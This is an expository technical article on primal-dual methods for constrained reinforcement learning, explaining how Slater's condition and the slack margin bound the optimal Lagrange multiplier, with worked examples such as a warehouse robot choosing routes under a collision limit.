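# Slater's condition and Lagrange multiplier bounds in primal-dual reinforcement learning

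## Constrained decision problems and the primal-dual method

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions that earn a high total reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep a second total within a limit, such as the number of collisions a robot has or the energy it uses. Primal-dual methods penalize the agent for exceeding the limit and adjust the weight of the penalty, called the Lagrange multiplier, as the agent learns. Most theorems about these methods assume Slater's condition, which holds when some way of behaving satisfies the limit with a margin. Many of the algorithms also take the size of this margin as an input, because it gives an upper bound on the optimal multiplier.

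### Policies, values and thresholds

The underlying model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. If an episode lasts H steps, the reward value V_r(π) is the expected total reward per episode under π. Some papers instead study an endless process and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Values then lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ) rather than 0 and H.

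A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal c, also between 0 and 1 per step, and a threshold b. Writing V_c(π) for the expected total of c, the problem is:

maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≥ b.

Suppose a warehouse robot works in episodes of 100 steps. Its reward is the number of parcels it delivers, and its operator allows at most two collisions per episode on average. This constraint is naturally written as a cost limit, J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C is the expected number of collisions and d = 2. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, and many others use this form. The constraint can also be written as V_c ≥ b, where the robot earns one point for every step without a collision and V_c is its expected total. Then V_c = 100 − J_C and b = 100 − 2 = 98. In general, for episodes of H steps, V_c = H − J_C and b = H − d. The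 distance to the limit is the same in both forms, since V_c − b = d − J_C. The constraint applies to the expected number of collisions, so a policy with an expected 1.9 satisfies it, although some episodes may have five.

Suppose the robot has only two routes and chooses one at the start of each episode.

| Route | Expected deliveries, V_r | Expected collisions, J_C | Constraint value, V_c | V_c − b |
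|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 4 | 96 | −2 |
| Long | 6 | 1 | 99 | +1 |

The short route exceeds the limit, and the long one leaves some of it unused. The best policy takes the short route with probability 1/3, which gives exactly two expected collisions and 7⅓ expected deliveries. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without such randomness, but a CMDP may not, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. The usual method of working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state can fail in a CMDP.

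### The Lagrangian and the two updates

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(V_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrangian L subtracts λ from the reward for every unit of shortfall in the constraint and adds λ for every unit of surplus. The max-min problem is to find the policy that maximizes the minimum of L over λ ≥ 0. This minimum is minus infinity if the policy violates the constraint, because λ can grow without limit, and V_r(π) if the policy satisfies it, because λ = 0 then minimizes L. The max-min problem therefore has the same solution as the constrained one.

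Primal-dual methods use the reverse order. For a fixed λ, the dual function D(λ) is the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. It is never below the constrained optimum, because the optimal policy π* has V_c(π*) ≥ b and so L(π*, λ) ≥ V_r(π*). The best multiplier λ* minimizes D. For finite state and action spaces, the minimum of D equals the constrained optimum. This property is called strong duality, and Chen, Dong and Wang (2021) use it in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. For the robot, D(λ) is the larger of 10 − 2λ (short route) and 6 + λ (long route). D reaches its minimum of 7⅓ where the two lines cross, at λ* = 4/3.

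The reverse order helps because V_r + λV_c is just the expected total of the combined signal r + λc. Once λ is fixed, the constraint is gone, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on what remains. A primal-dual algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy π for the combined reward r + λc.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ − η(V_c(π) − b)), where η is a small step size.

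If the robot collides too often, V_c(π) − b is negative, and step 2 raises λ. Collision-free steps then count for more in the combined reward, and the next policy improvement makes the robot more cautious. If the robot stays well inside the limit, λ falls and deliveries count for more again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation. It also warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly permits violations, while one that reacts too sharply produces an overcautious policy. When π is the best policy for the current λ, V_c(π) − b is a slope of D at λ, so step 2 moves λ downhill on the dual function. Many algorithms also cap λ at U, and choosing U requires a bound on λ*.

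Algorithms differ in how far they carry step 1. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, find an optimal policy for each new λ. Making a single small improvement to the policy instead takes less computation. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, do this by multiplying each action's probability by an exponential factor that grows with the action's advantage, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average choice under r + λc. With exact values and one parameter for each state-action pair, they prove that after T rounds the average loss of reward and the average constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, regardless of the number of states and actions.

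### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Such a simple procedure can find a global optimum, but this is less obvious than the robot example suggests. Ding and colleagues construct a small CMDP in which the reward value is not a concave function of the action probabilities and the set of policies satisfying the constraint is not convex. A change of variables removes both problems.

The occupancy measure q_h(s,a) of a policy is the probability that at step h the agent is in state s and takes action a. Both values are linear in it: V_r is the sum of q_h(s,a)·r_h(s,a) over all steps, states and actions, and V_c is the same sum with c in place of r. The conditions that make a table of numbers a genuine occupancy measure are linear as well. No entry is negative, the first step matches the starting distribution, and from then on the probability of being in a state equals the probability flowing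 into it:

Σ_a q_h(s,a) = Σ_{s',a'} P_{h−1}(s | s',a') q_{h−1}(s',a').

Here P_{h−1}(s | s',a') is the probability of moving from s' to s under action a' at step h−1. A tabular CMDP, one small enough to list every state and action, is therefore a linear program that maximizes a linear function of q subject to these conditions and the constraint V_c ≥ b. The policy recovered from q takes action a in state s at step h with probability q_h(s,a) divided by the sum of q_h(s,·) over all actions.

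One can solve this program directly if the transition probabilities are known and the tables are small. But it has a variable for every combination of step, state and action. When the agent must learn the transitions, the optimistic version that Efroni and colleagues solve in each episode has a variable for every combination of step, state, action and next state. Practitioners favour primal-dual methods because they avoid the large program and work with neural network policies.

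### Why the guarantee often concerns an average

When the two updates run on the robot with a small η, the algorithm chooses the better route for the current λ in each round. Below λ = 4/3 the short route is better, the shortfall is 2, and λ rises by 2η. Above 4/3 the long route is better, the surplus is 1, and λ falls by η. λ settles into a narrow band around 4/3, while the policy keeps switching between the routes. To keep λ in the band, the algorithm must pick the long route twice as often as the short one, so the average over many rounds is the optimal mix of 1/3 short and 2/3 long. The last policy is always a single route, so it is either unsafe (the short route) or slower than necessary (the long route).

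Setting λ to exactly 4/3 would not help, because both routes would then score the same and maximising the combined reward would not favour the right mix of the two. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a monitoring robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. No fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees a policy that meets these requirements. The paper's method keeps updating the multiplier after training and uses a policy that takes λ as an extra input. The resulting behaviour meets the constraints in the long run, although no single policy used along the way need be close to optimal.

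The more common answer is to store every policy the algorithm produced, draw one at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. This mixture policy averages occupancy measures, which is the right quantity to average. Averaging action probabilities state by state can give different behaviour, as Chen and colleagues caution. For example, a two-step task might end in a crash only if the agent accelerates twice. If policy A always accelerates and policy B never does, choosing between them by coin toss at the start gives a crash half the time, while tossing a new coin at each step gives a crash a quarter of the time. Averaging the occupancy measures and then dividing, as above, gives a single policy that correctly matches the mixture's crash rate of one half.

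Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a mixture requires memory to store all the policies and, more seriously, satisfies the constraint only on average over the random draw of a policy. Any single stored policy may violate it badly. Guarantees for the last policy exist, usually for methods that add a regularizing term to the objective.

### Measuring loss and violation

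Over K episodes with policies π_1 to π_K, the standard scores are the regret and the cumulative violation, here in the form that Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020) use in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*:

Regret(K) = Σ_k (V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k))

Violation(K) = max(0, Σ_k (b − V_c(π_k)))

Regret and cumulative violation should both grow more slowly than K, so that their averages per episode tend to zero. Cumulative violation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. If the robot repeats the cycle short, long, long, each cycle has one shortfall of 2 and two surpluses of 1, which cancel. The robot also delivers 22 parcels in each three-episode cycle, which matches the optimal average. Regret and cumulative violation are therefore both zero after every full cycle, even though a third of the episodes break the limit.

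Hard violation closes this loophole by counting only the shortfalls:

Hard violation(K) = Σ_k max(0, b − V_c(π_k))

For the cycling robot, the stricter score, which does not let safe episodes cancel violations, grows by 2 every three episodes indefinitely. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, argue for this score on practical grounds, since driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for having hit a wall in this one. Efroni and colleagues could bound the stricter score for their linear-programming algorithms, but only the version with cancellation for their Lagrangian ones. They left open whether a primal-dual method could bound the stricter score. Müller and colleagues showed that one can for tabular problems, using a regularized update. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic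 Hard Constraints*, set an even stricter requirement that, with high probability, V_c(π_k) ≥ b in every episode, including the first, before the agent has any data.

Other papers evaluate only the policy that the algorithm returns, not its behavior during learning. That policy must come within ε of the optimal reward value. Relaxed feasibility also requires V_c ≥ b − ε, where b is the constraint threshold, while strict feasibility requires V_c ≥ b. Vaswani and colleagues achieve strict feasibility by using a threshold slightly higher than b, so that estimation errors do not push V_c below b. This works only if some policy can meet the higher threshold.

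### Slater's condition and three different assumptions

Slater's condition holds when at least one policy has V_c(π) > b. Such a policy is strictly feasible, and the slack ζ is the largest margin any policy achieves, ζ = max_π V_c(π) − b. With several constraints, a single policy must satisfy all of them strictly, and ζ is the largest value that a policy's smallest margin can take. The robot's slack is 1, achieved by the long route. If the operator allowed only one collision on average, the long route would still be feasible but the slack would be zero. A limit of zero expected collisions has zero slack whenever it can be met, because the number of collisions can't be negative. ζ also depends on units. Some papers divide values by the horizon, so their slack is a fraction, while ours is a count.

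In a finite CMDP, strong duality does not depend on Slater's condition. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) likewise proves strong duality without the condition for a class of average-reward problems, then uses it to bound the optimal multiplier. An algorithm needs more than the existence of a strictly feasible policy to use that bound, and the literature often conflates three assumptions.

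The weakest assumption is that a strictly feasible policy exists. Efroni and colleagues assume this and describe the policy as unknown. But the step size of their dual algorithm includes a ratio whose denominator is the margin by which that policy satisfies the constraints. Running the algorithm as written therefore requires a value for the margin, which the existence assumption does not provide.

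A second assumption is that the agent knows a strictly feasible policy. It needs one to satisfy the constraint from the first episode. Zuo and Stradi explicitly assume this, along with an upper bound on the policy's expected costs. They distinguish the known policy's margin from ζ, which is unknown and may be far larger. If a robot's operator supplies the policy "short route with probability 0.3", the robot starts with a margin of 0.1, a tenth of the long route's margin.

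The third assumption is that the size of the slack, or at least a positive lower bound on it, is known. Even when a safe policy is known, its margin in an unfamiliar environment still has to be measured. In their 2023 paper, Ding and colleagues call Slater's condition mild because one usually knows a strictly feasible policy. That supports the second assumption, but their algorithm also needs the third, because it confines the multiplier to an interval whose upper end is 2/((1−γ)ζ), where ζ is the margin of such a policy. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) also calls the condition mild and widely adopted, and sets a constant to 2H divided by the slack. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) lists prior knowledge of the slack constant as a separate assumption. Vaswani and colleagues also take ζ as an input, but show that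 extra queries to a simulator can estimate it to within a factor of two.

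## How slack bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier

An optimal multiplier λ* is the rate at which the best achievable reward falls when the constraint threshold rises slightly. A policy that satisfies the constraint with slack limits how large λ* can be. The Lagrangian adds λ* to that policy's reward for every unit of slack, so if λ* were large enough, the policy's Lagrangian value would exceed the constrained optimum, which strong duality rules out.

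### From strong duality to a bound

Let π* be an optimal policy and let π̄ be the policy with the largest margin, so that V_c(π̄) − b = ζ, with ζ > 0. The derivation has three steps:

1. V_r(π*) = D(λ*), by strong duality.
2. D(λ*) ≥ L(π̄, λ*), because π̄ is one of the policies over which D takes the maximum.
3. L(π̄, λ*) = V_r(π̄) + λ*ζ, by the definition of the Lagrangian.

Together they give V_r(π*) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*ζ. Subtracting V_r(π̄) and dividing by ζ yields

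λ* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) / ζ.

Ding and colleagues (2023) prove this bound for discounted problems. Their argument works when π̄ is any policy with a positive margin m, not only one with the largest margin, and the bound then has m in place of ζ.

For the warehouse robot's long route, the bound is (7⅓ − 6)/1 = 4/3, which equals λ*. The policy "short route with probability 0.3" has a margin of only 0.1, but it delivers 7.2 parcels, so its bound is also (7⅓ − 7.2)/0.1 = 4/3. The small margin doesn't loosen the bound because the policy loses very little reward.

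Before learning starts, a designer rarely knows the difference between the two reward values. But the difference is at most H in an episode of H steps and at most 1/(1−γ) in a discounted problem. This gives the cruder bounds that most papers use:

λ* ≤ H/ζ and λ* ≤ 1/((1−γ)ζ).

The crude bound H/ζ can be very loose. For the robot, it is 100/1 = 100, which is 75 times λ*. Replacing ζ with the margin of 0.1 raises the crude bound to 1,000, although the sharp bound does not change.

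Papers that rescale values to lie between 0 and 1 write the crude bound as 1/ζ. This is the same bound, since rescaling also divides the slack by H, or multiplies it by 1−γ in the discounted setting. Putting a rescaled slack into H/ζ makes the bound H times too large.

### The multiplier as an exchange rate

The gap between the sharp bound and λ* has a simple explanation in terms of prices. Write v(τ) for the highest reward value that any policy can achieve when the threshold is b + τ. A positive τ tightens the constraint and a negative τ loosens it. Ding and colleagues show that

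v(τ) ≤ v(0) − λ*τ.

To see why, take any policy π with V_c(π) ≥ b + τ. Its Lagrangian value L(π, λ*) is at least V_r(π) + λ*τ, and by strong duality it is at most v(0). So every such policy, including the best one, satisfies V_r(π) ≤ v(0) − λ*τ.

Applying this inequality in both directions shows that λ* is at most the reward lost per unit of tightening and at least the reward gained per unit of loosening. If the robot's operator tightens the limit from two collisions to one, the optimum falls from 7⅓ parcels to 6, a loss of 4/3 parcels per collision. Loosening the limit from two collisions to four raises the optimum to 10, a gain of 2⅔ parcels, which is also 4/3 per collision. The two bounds are equal, so λ* must be 4/3.

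In general the rates differ because v is concave, so each further unit of tightening reduces reward by at least as much as the one before. The sharp bound is the average loss of reward per unit as tightening increases from zero to the maximum ζ, whereas λ* reflects only the rate at the start of that range. The bound is loose when the last units of tightening reduce reward much more than the first.

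Suppose the robot can also stay parked, with no deliveries and no collisions. The slack rises from 1 to 2, since the parked robot is two collisions below the limit. The best policy still mixes the short and long routes, so λ* is still 4/3. But the parked policy gives a bound of 7⅓/2 = 3⅔, because parking gives up every delivery. The long route gives a tighter bound even though it has half the slack. In a tabular CMDP, some policy always gives a bound equal to the largest optimal multiplier, because v is piecewise linear and the best policy for a slightly higher threshold loses exactly that much reward per unit of slack.

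### Near-optimal multipliers

The same argument covers multipliers that are not optimal. Take any λ ≥ 0 whose dual value D(λ) is at most some number a. Then a ≥ D(λ) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λζ, and so

λ ≤ (a − V_r(π̄)) / ζ.

The multipliers with D(λ) ≤ a form a sublevel set of the dual function, and this inequality bounds the whole set. Setting a equal to the constrained optimum recovers the bound on λ*. Angelia Nedić and Asuman Ozdaglar gave the general lemma for convex optimization in their 2009 work on subgradient methods. Ding and colleagues take their proof from a later textbook by Amir Beck.

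The lemma can bound λ* even when the constrained optimum is unknown. For any trial multiplier λ₀, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can compute D(λ₀). Since λ* minimizes D, it lies in the sublevel set with a = D(λ₀), and therefore λ* ≤ (D(λ₀) − V_r(π̄))/ζ. For the two-route robot, λ₀ = 0, which ignores the collision limit, gives D(0) = 10 and a bound of 10 − 6 = 4. Using λ₀ = 1 gives D(1) = 8 and a bound of 2. Both are far below the crude bound of 100, but each requires solving one unconstrained problem and knowing the long route's reward value. Chen and colleagues likewise allow any valid bound on the optimal value in place of the optimum, and they note that the structure of a particular application often gives a better bound.

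The lemma also shows that if D(λ) is within δ of its minimum, λ exceeds the sharp bound by at most δ/ζ. With a slack of ζ = 0.01, a dual error of δ = 1 allows an excess of up to 100. For large λ the dual function rises at rate ζ, so when the slack is small the function is nearly flat there, and multipliers that are far apart can have almost the same dual value.

### Several constraints

With several constraints V_{c,i} ≥ b_i, each has its own multiplier λ_i. Let π̄ now be a policy that satisfies every constraint by at least ζ. Step 3 becomes

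L(π̄, λ*) = V_r(π̄) + Σ_i λ_i*(V_{c,i}(π̄) − b_i) ≥ V_r(π̄) + ζ Σ_i λ_i*,

and the rest of the derivation is unchanged:

Σ_i λ_i* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) / ζ.

Hong and Tewari (2024) prove this version for agents that learn from a fixed dataset in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*. The bound applies to the sum of the multipliers, so adding a constraint loosens it only if that constraint reduces ζ. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of ratio to bound the Euclidean length of the multiplier vector, which is slightly weaker because the length of a vector of nonnegative numbers never exceeds their sum.

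Replacing every margin by the smallest one discards information. If π̄ satisfies constraint i by m_i, the derivation gives Σ_i m_i λ_i* ≤ V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄), so each λ_i* is at most the reward difference divided by that constraint's own margin. Suppose the two-route robot also has an energy limit, which the long route meets with 10 units to spare. The collision multiplier is then at most 4/3, but the energy multiplier is at most (4/3)/10, or about 0.13. If the energy limit lowers the constrained optimum, both bounds are smaller. An algorithm that receives only ζ = 1 must use the same bound for both multipliers.

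### Small slack permits a large multiplier

A problem with two actions shows how much the slack alone can reveal about λ*. The agent makes one choice at the start of the episode:

- Action 1 has reward value H and constraint value b − ζ.
- Action 2 has reward value 0 and constraint value b + ζ.

The threshold b lies between ζ and H − ζ, so that both constraint values are possible. If the agent takes action 1 with probability p, its constraint value is b + (1 − 2p)ζ, which meets the threshold only when p ≤ 1/2. The best policy therefore mixes the actions equally and earns H/2. The dual function D(λ) is the larger of H − λζ (action 1) and λζ (action 2). These are equal at

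λ* = H/(2ζ).

With action 2 as the strictly feasible policy, the sharp bound is (H/2 − 0)/ζ. This equals the optimal multiplier, so no bound in terms of the reward difference and the slack can be better.

The second version changes only the reward of action 2, from 0 to H − kζ, where k is a fixed number no larger than H/ζ. The dual function becomes the larger of H − λζ and H − kζ + λζ. The two are equal at λ* = k/2, which does not depend on ζ. The table compares the two versions for H = 10 and k = 4.

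| Slack ζ | Crude bound H/ζ | λ* when action 2 earns 0 | λ* when action 2 earns 10 − 4ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |

The last two columns have the same slack and the same constraint values for both actions, but they differ in how much reward is lost per unit of constraint value gained. In the original version, switching from action 1 to action 2 always loses 10 units of reward, however small the gain in constraint value. In the modified version, the loss shrinks along with the gain. At ζ = 0.01, action 2 earns 9.96, which is 0.04 less than action 1, and its constraint value is 0.02 higher, so the switch loses 2 units of reward per unit of constraint value.

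A small slack therefore allows a large multiplier but does not guarantee one. An algorithm given only H and ζ must still allow for the worst case. If action 1 falls short of the threshold by δ instead of ζ, while action 2 keeps its reward of 0 and its surplus of ζ, then λ* = H/(δ + ζ). As δ shrinks towards zero, λ* approaches the crude bound H/ζ, so no smaller bound that depends only on H and ζ holds for every problem. This worst case underlies both the use of the bound to cap the multiplier and the extra samples that small slack can require.

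Units can also make a multiplier large. If the operator measures collisions in hundreds, the constraint values, the threshold and the slack all shrink by a factor of 100, and λ* grows by the same factor, but the robot's behavior does not change. A slack of 0.01 therefore means little without the scale of the constraint. The product λ*ζ does not depend on the units, and it is at most the reward difference V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄).

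### What fails at zero slack

When ζ = 0, step 3 of the derivation reads L(π̄, λ*) = V_r(π̄). The λ* term has vanished, so the derivation gives no upper bound on λ*. In terms of exchange rates, the upper bound comes from the reward lost by tightening the threshold, but no policy can meet a tighter one. Only the lower bound from loosening the threshold remains.

Every feasible tabular CMDP nevertheless has a finite optimal multiplier. By linear-programming duality, any linear program with a finite optimum has an optimal dual solution, which here includes λ*. When the robot's limit is one collision, the slack is zero and the dual function is the larger of 10 − 3λ and 6. This function equals its minimum of 6 for every λ ≥ 4/3, so all of these multipliers are optimal.

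The same thing happens in any feasible problem with one constraint and zero slack. Every policy has V_c(π) − b ≤ 0, so raising λ never increases any policy's Lagrangian, and therefore never increases D. If a multiplier minimizes D, every larger one does too. With several constraints and ζ = 0, some nonnegative weighted sum of the margins is at most zero for every policy, and raising optimal multipliers in proportion to those weights keeps D at its minimum. In a feasible tabular CMDP, the set of optimal multipliers is therefore bounded exactly when Slater's condition holds.

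When the slack is zero, it does not bound even the smallest optimal multiplier, which was 4/3 for the robot. Suppose action 1 has reward value H and constraint value b − δ, and action 2 has reward value 0 and constraint value b. The slack is zero for every δ > 0, but the smallest optimal multiplier is H/δ. With H = 10, this multiplier is 10 for δ = 1 and 1,000 for δ = 0.01.

Hong and Tewari point out that slightly loosening the threshold of a feasible problem creates slack. Lowering b by ε guarantees a slack of at least ε, so the optimal multiplier for the loosened problem is at most H/ε. The returned policy may then miss the original threshold by ε, and a smaller ε gives a larger bound on the multiplier.

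### Strong duality and bounded multipliers are different properties

Papers often introduce Slater's condition as the assumption that guarantees strong duality. Hong and Tewari describe it this way, although their states and actions are finite and strong duality would hold without it. Their proof uses the condition to divide by the margin in its final step. Chen and colleagues separate the two roles more clearly, citing a classical theorem by Eitan Altman for strong duality in finite CMDPs and using Slater's condition to bound the multipliers. For strong duality in countably infinite state spaces, they also assume that the costs have a common lower bound.

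Outside linear programming, zero slack can even leave a problem with no finite optimal multiplier. Consider the convex problem of minimizing x subject to x² ≤ 0. The only feasible point is x = 0, so the optimal value is 0. For λ > 0, the Lagrangian x + λx² is smallest at x = −1/(2λ), where its value is −1/(4λ). This value approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. Strong duality therefore holds in the sense that the dual and the original problem have the same optimal value, but no finite multiplier attains it.

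Consider minimizing x subject to x² ≤ ε, where the point x = 0 satisfies the constraint with slack ε. The optimal value is −√ε, and the optimal multiplier is 1/(2√ε). The multiplier measures how fast the optimal value improves as the constraint is loosened, and this rate grows as ε shrinks, becoming infinite at ε = 0. This cannot happen in a tabular CMDP, because its optimal value is piecewise linear in the threshold and each piece has a finite slope.

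Average-reward problems, where the agent acts forever and the two values are its long-run averages per step, are a less obvious case. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* studies problems in which the agent can travel between any two states, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The paper considers stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The occupancy measures of these policies need not form a convex set, so the constrained problem is not a linear program.

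The proof derives strong duality from geometry. The set of occupancy measures contains all the corners and the whole interior of a polytope (a shape with flat sides), but lacks some of its other boundary points. For a fixed λ, some corner maximizes the Lagrangian, so the missing points do not affect the dual function. If some interior point exceeds the constraint threshold, moving from it towards the polytope's constrained optimum gives achievable points arbitrarily close to that optimum. If none does, the slack is zero and the feasible points form a flat face of the polytope, whose corners are all achievable. In both cases, the constrained problem has the same optimal value as a linear program over the polytope, so a finite optimal multiplier exists by linear-programming duality. The slack enters only afterwards, in the bound λ* ≤ 1/ζ for the paper's algorithm.

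An example in the paper shows that the multiplier can exist even when no optimal stationary policy does. The agent can stay in its current state or move to the other of two states. Staying in state 1 earns one constraint point, staying in state 2 earns one unit of reward, and moving earns neither. The average constraint value must be at least 1/2. Ideally, the agent would spend half its time in each state and lose no steps to moving. A stationary policy that moves very rarely can get arbitrarily close to an average reward of 1/2, but it cannot reach 1/2, because a policy that never moves stays in one state forever.

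The dual function of this problem is max(1, λ) − λ/2, which has its minimum of 1/2 at λ* = 1. The policy that stays in state 1 forever has a margin of 1/2 and earns no reward, so the sharp bound is (1/2 − 0)/(1/2) = 1, which again equals λ*. The derivation still works because it uses only the optimal value, not a policy that attains it.

Algorithms still use the slack even though the duality theorem no longer requires Slater's condition. For example, the algorithm in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026), which builds on this setting, takes the slack as an input. It replaces the multiplier with a running record of past violation, which the agent treats as part of its state. The penalty for further violation grows with that record up to a fixed maximum rate.

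## How algorithms use the bound as a cap on the multiplier

Many algorithms that take the slack ζ as an input use it to set an upper limit U on the multiplier. After each update, the algorithm projects the multiplier onto the interval [0, U], moving it to the nearest endpoint if it falls outside. In a discounted problem, λ* is at most 1/((1−γ)ζ), so any U above that value keeps λ* inside the interval. The usual choice is twice this bound, and the factor of two comes from the proof that the constraint violation shrinks.

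### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

A standard example is the 2023 method of Ding and colleagues, which updates the policy with a natural gradient. An ordinary policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the objective fastest, where the size of a change is how far the parameters move. A natural gradient method instead measures size by how much the action probabilities change. With one parameter per state-action pair, this leads to the exponential update described earlier.

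The designer fixes the number of rounds T and sets U = 2/((1−γ)ζ). The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions and with λ_0 = 0. Round t has four steps:

1. **Evaluation.** Compute V_c(π_t) and each action's advantages A_r and A_c, for the reward and for the constraint signal.
2. **Policy update.** Multiply π_t(a|s) by exp(η₁(A_r(s,a) + λ_t A_c(s,a))/(1−γ)), then rescale the probabilities in each state so that they sum to one.
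3. **Multiplier step.** Compute λ' = λ_t − η₂(V_c(π_t) − b).
4. **Projection.** Set λ_{t+1} = min(U, max(0, λ')).

After T rounds, the guarantee applies to the average of the policies' occupancy measures, not to each round's policy. Ding and colleagues prove that step 2 never lowers the combined value V_r + λ_t V_c, but it may lower either V_r or V_c.

The step sizes are η₁ = 2 log n, where n is the number of actions, and η₂ = 2(1−γ)/√T. Neither contains the slack. The method guarantees that

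average loss of reward ≤ 7/((1−γ)²√T),

average violation ≤ (2/ζ + 4ζ)/((1−γ)²√T).

The slack ζ therefore appears in the cap and the violation bound, but not in the reward bound. When ζ is small, the number of rounds needed to guarantee a violation of at most ε is proportional to 1/(ζ²ε²).

Part of the average violation comes from the multiplier's slow start. The multiplier begins at zero and rises by η₂ for each unit of shortfall, so shortfalls totalling λ*/η₂ must accumulate before it reaches λ*. These shortfalls add λ*/(η₂T) = λ*/(2(1−γ)√T) to the average violation over T rounds. Since λ* can be nearly as large as 1/((1−γ)ζ), this contribution can grow like 1/ζ.

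The two-action example with H = 10 and ζ = 0.1, where λ* = 50, fits the discounted setting if γ = 0.9, because values then also lie between 0 and 10. The policy keeps switching, as it did for the two-route robot, but the multiplier swings much more widely. Once λ passes 50, the policy updates favor action 2, but they must first undo the accumulated preference for action 1. In a long run, λ climbs to about 100 before the policy switches. λ then falls back towards zero, and the cycle repeats.

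The same kind of cap works when the algorithm has to estimate values from data. In their 2020 paper on episodic problems, Ding and colleagues project the multiplier onto [0, 2H/ζ] and use a step size of 1/√K over K episodes. They update the multiplier using a deliberately optimistic estimate of V_c, which encourages exploration. ζ does not appear in their stated regret and violation bounds, but the algorithm needs it to set the cap.

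Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021), in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, study an agent that learns from a single continuous stream of experience. Each new observation updates the value estimates, the policy and the multipliers, with the value estimates changing fastest. The cap on each multiplier is again 2/((1−γ)ζ). Apart from a logarithmic factor, the average loss and violation shrink like K^(−1/6) after K observations, a much slower rate than the 1/√T achieved when the values are exact.

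### From a joint bound to a violation bound

The proofs for these methods first bound a weighted sum of the reward gap and the violation. The argument is shortest for the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues, which finds the best policy π_t for each λ_t. The outline below omits their rounding of the multiplier to a grid. Let B be an upper bound on |V_c(π) − b|, such as H or 1/(1−γ), and let π̄ be the mixture of all T policies.

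Because π_t is the best policy for λ_t, its Lagrangian value is at least that of π*, which is at least V_r(π*). Hence

V_r(π*) − V_r(π_t) ≤ λ_t(V_c(π_t) − b).

Next, take any fixed λ between 0 and U and follow the squared distance from λ_t to λ. Projection onto [0, U] never increases the distance to a point inside the interval, so

(λ_{t+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_t − λ)² − 2η(λ_t − λ)(V_c(π_t) − b) + η²B².

Summing over the rounds and combining the result with the previous inequality gives

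V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄) + λ(b − V_c(π̄)) ≤ λ²/(2ηT) + ηB²/2.

This holds for every λ in [0, U]. With λ = 0, the reward gap is at most ηB²/2. If π̄ violates the constraint, setting λ = U bounds the reward gap plus U times the violation. The natural policy gradient method makes only one policy update per round, so its proof has a few extra terms, which also shrink as T grows.

A joint bound does not by itself limit the violation, because an unsafe policy can earn more than π* and make the reward gap negative. In the following lemma, which handles this case, x = max(0, b − V_c(π)) is the violation of a policy π.

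**Lemma.** Suppose V_r(π*) − V_r(π) + Cx ≤ δ, where C > 0 and C ≥ 2λ*. Then x ≤ 2δ/C.

*Proof.* The policy π meets a threshold loosened by x, so the exchange-rate inequality from the previous section gives V_r(π) ≤ V_r(π*) + λ*x. The reward gap is therefore at least −λ*x. Putting this into the joint bound gives (C − λ*)x ≤ δ. Since C ≥ 2λ*, C − λ* is at least C/2, so x ≤ 2δ/C.

In other words, the joint bound charges C for each unit of violation, which can earn at most λ* in extra reward.

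### Why the cap needs room above λ*

If C equals λ*, the penalty can only cancel the gain from a violation, and the joint bound doesn't limit the violation. The warehouse robot's short route earns 10 parcels, 2⅔ more than the optimum, and exceeds the collision limit by 2. With C = λ* = 4/3, its joint sum is −2⅔ + (4/3)·2 = 0, so the route satisfies the joint bound even for δ = 0. With C = 8/3, twice λ*, the sum rises to 8/3. For δ = 8/3, the lemma then limits the violation x to at most 2, which is the route's violation.

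Vaswani and colleagues use the sharper form x ≤ δ/(C − λ*), where x is the constraint violation, which requires only C > λ*. The guarantee weakens quickly as C approaches λ*. With C = 2λ* the violation is at most δ/λ*, but with C = 1.01λ* the limit is 100 times as large. Setting C to twice the slack bound guarantees C ≥ 2λ* without any further knowledge of λ*.

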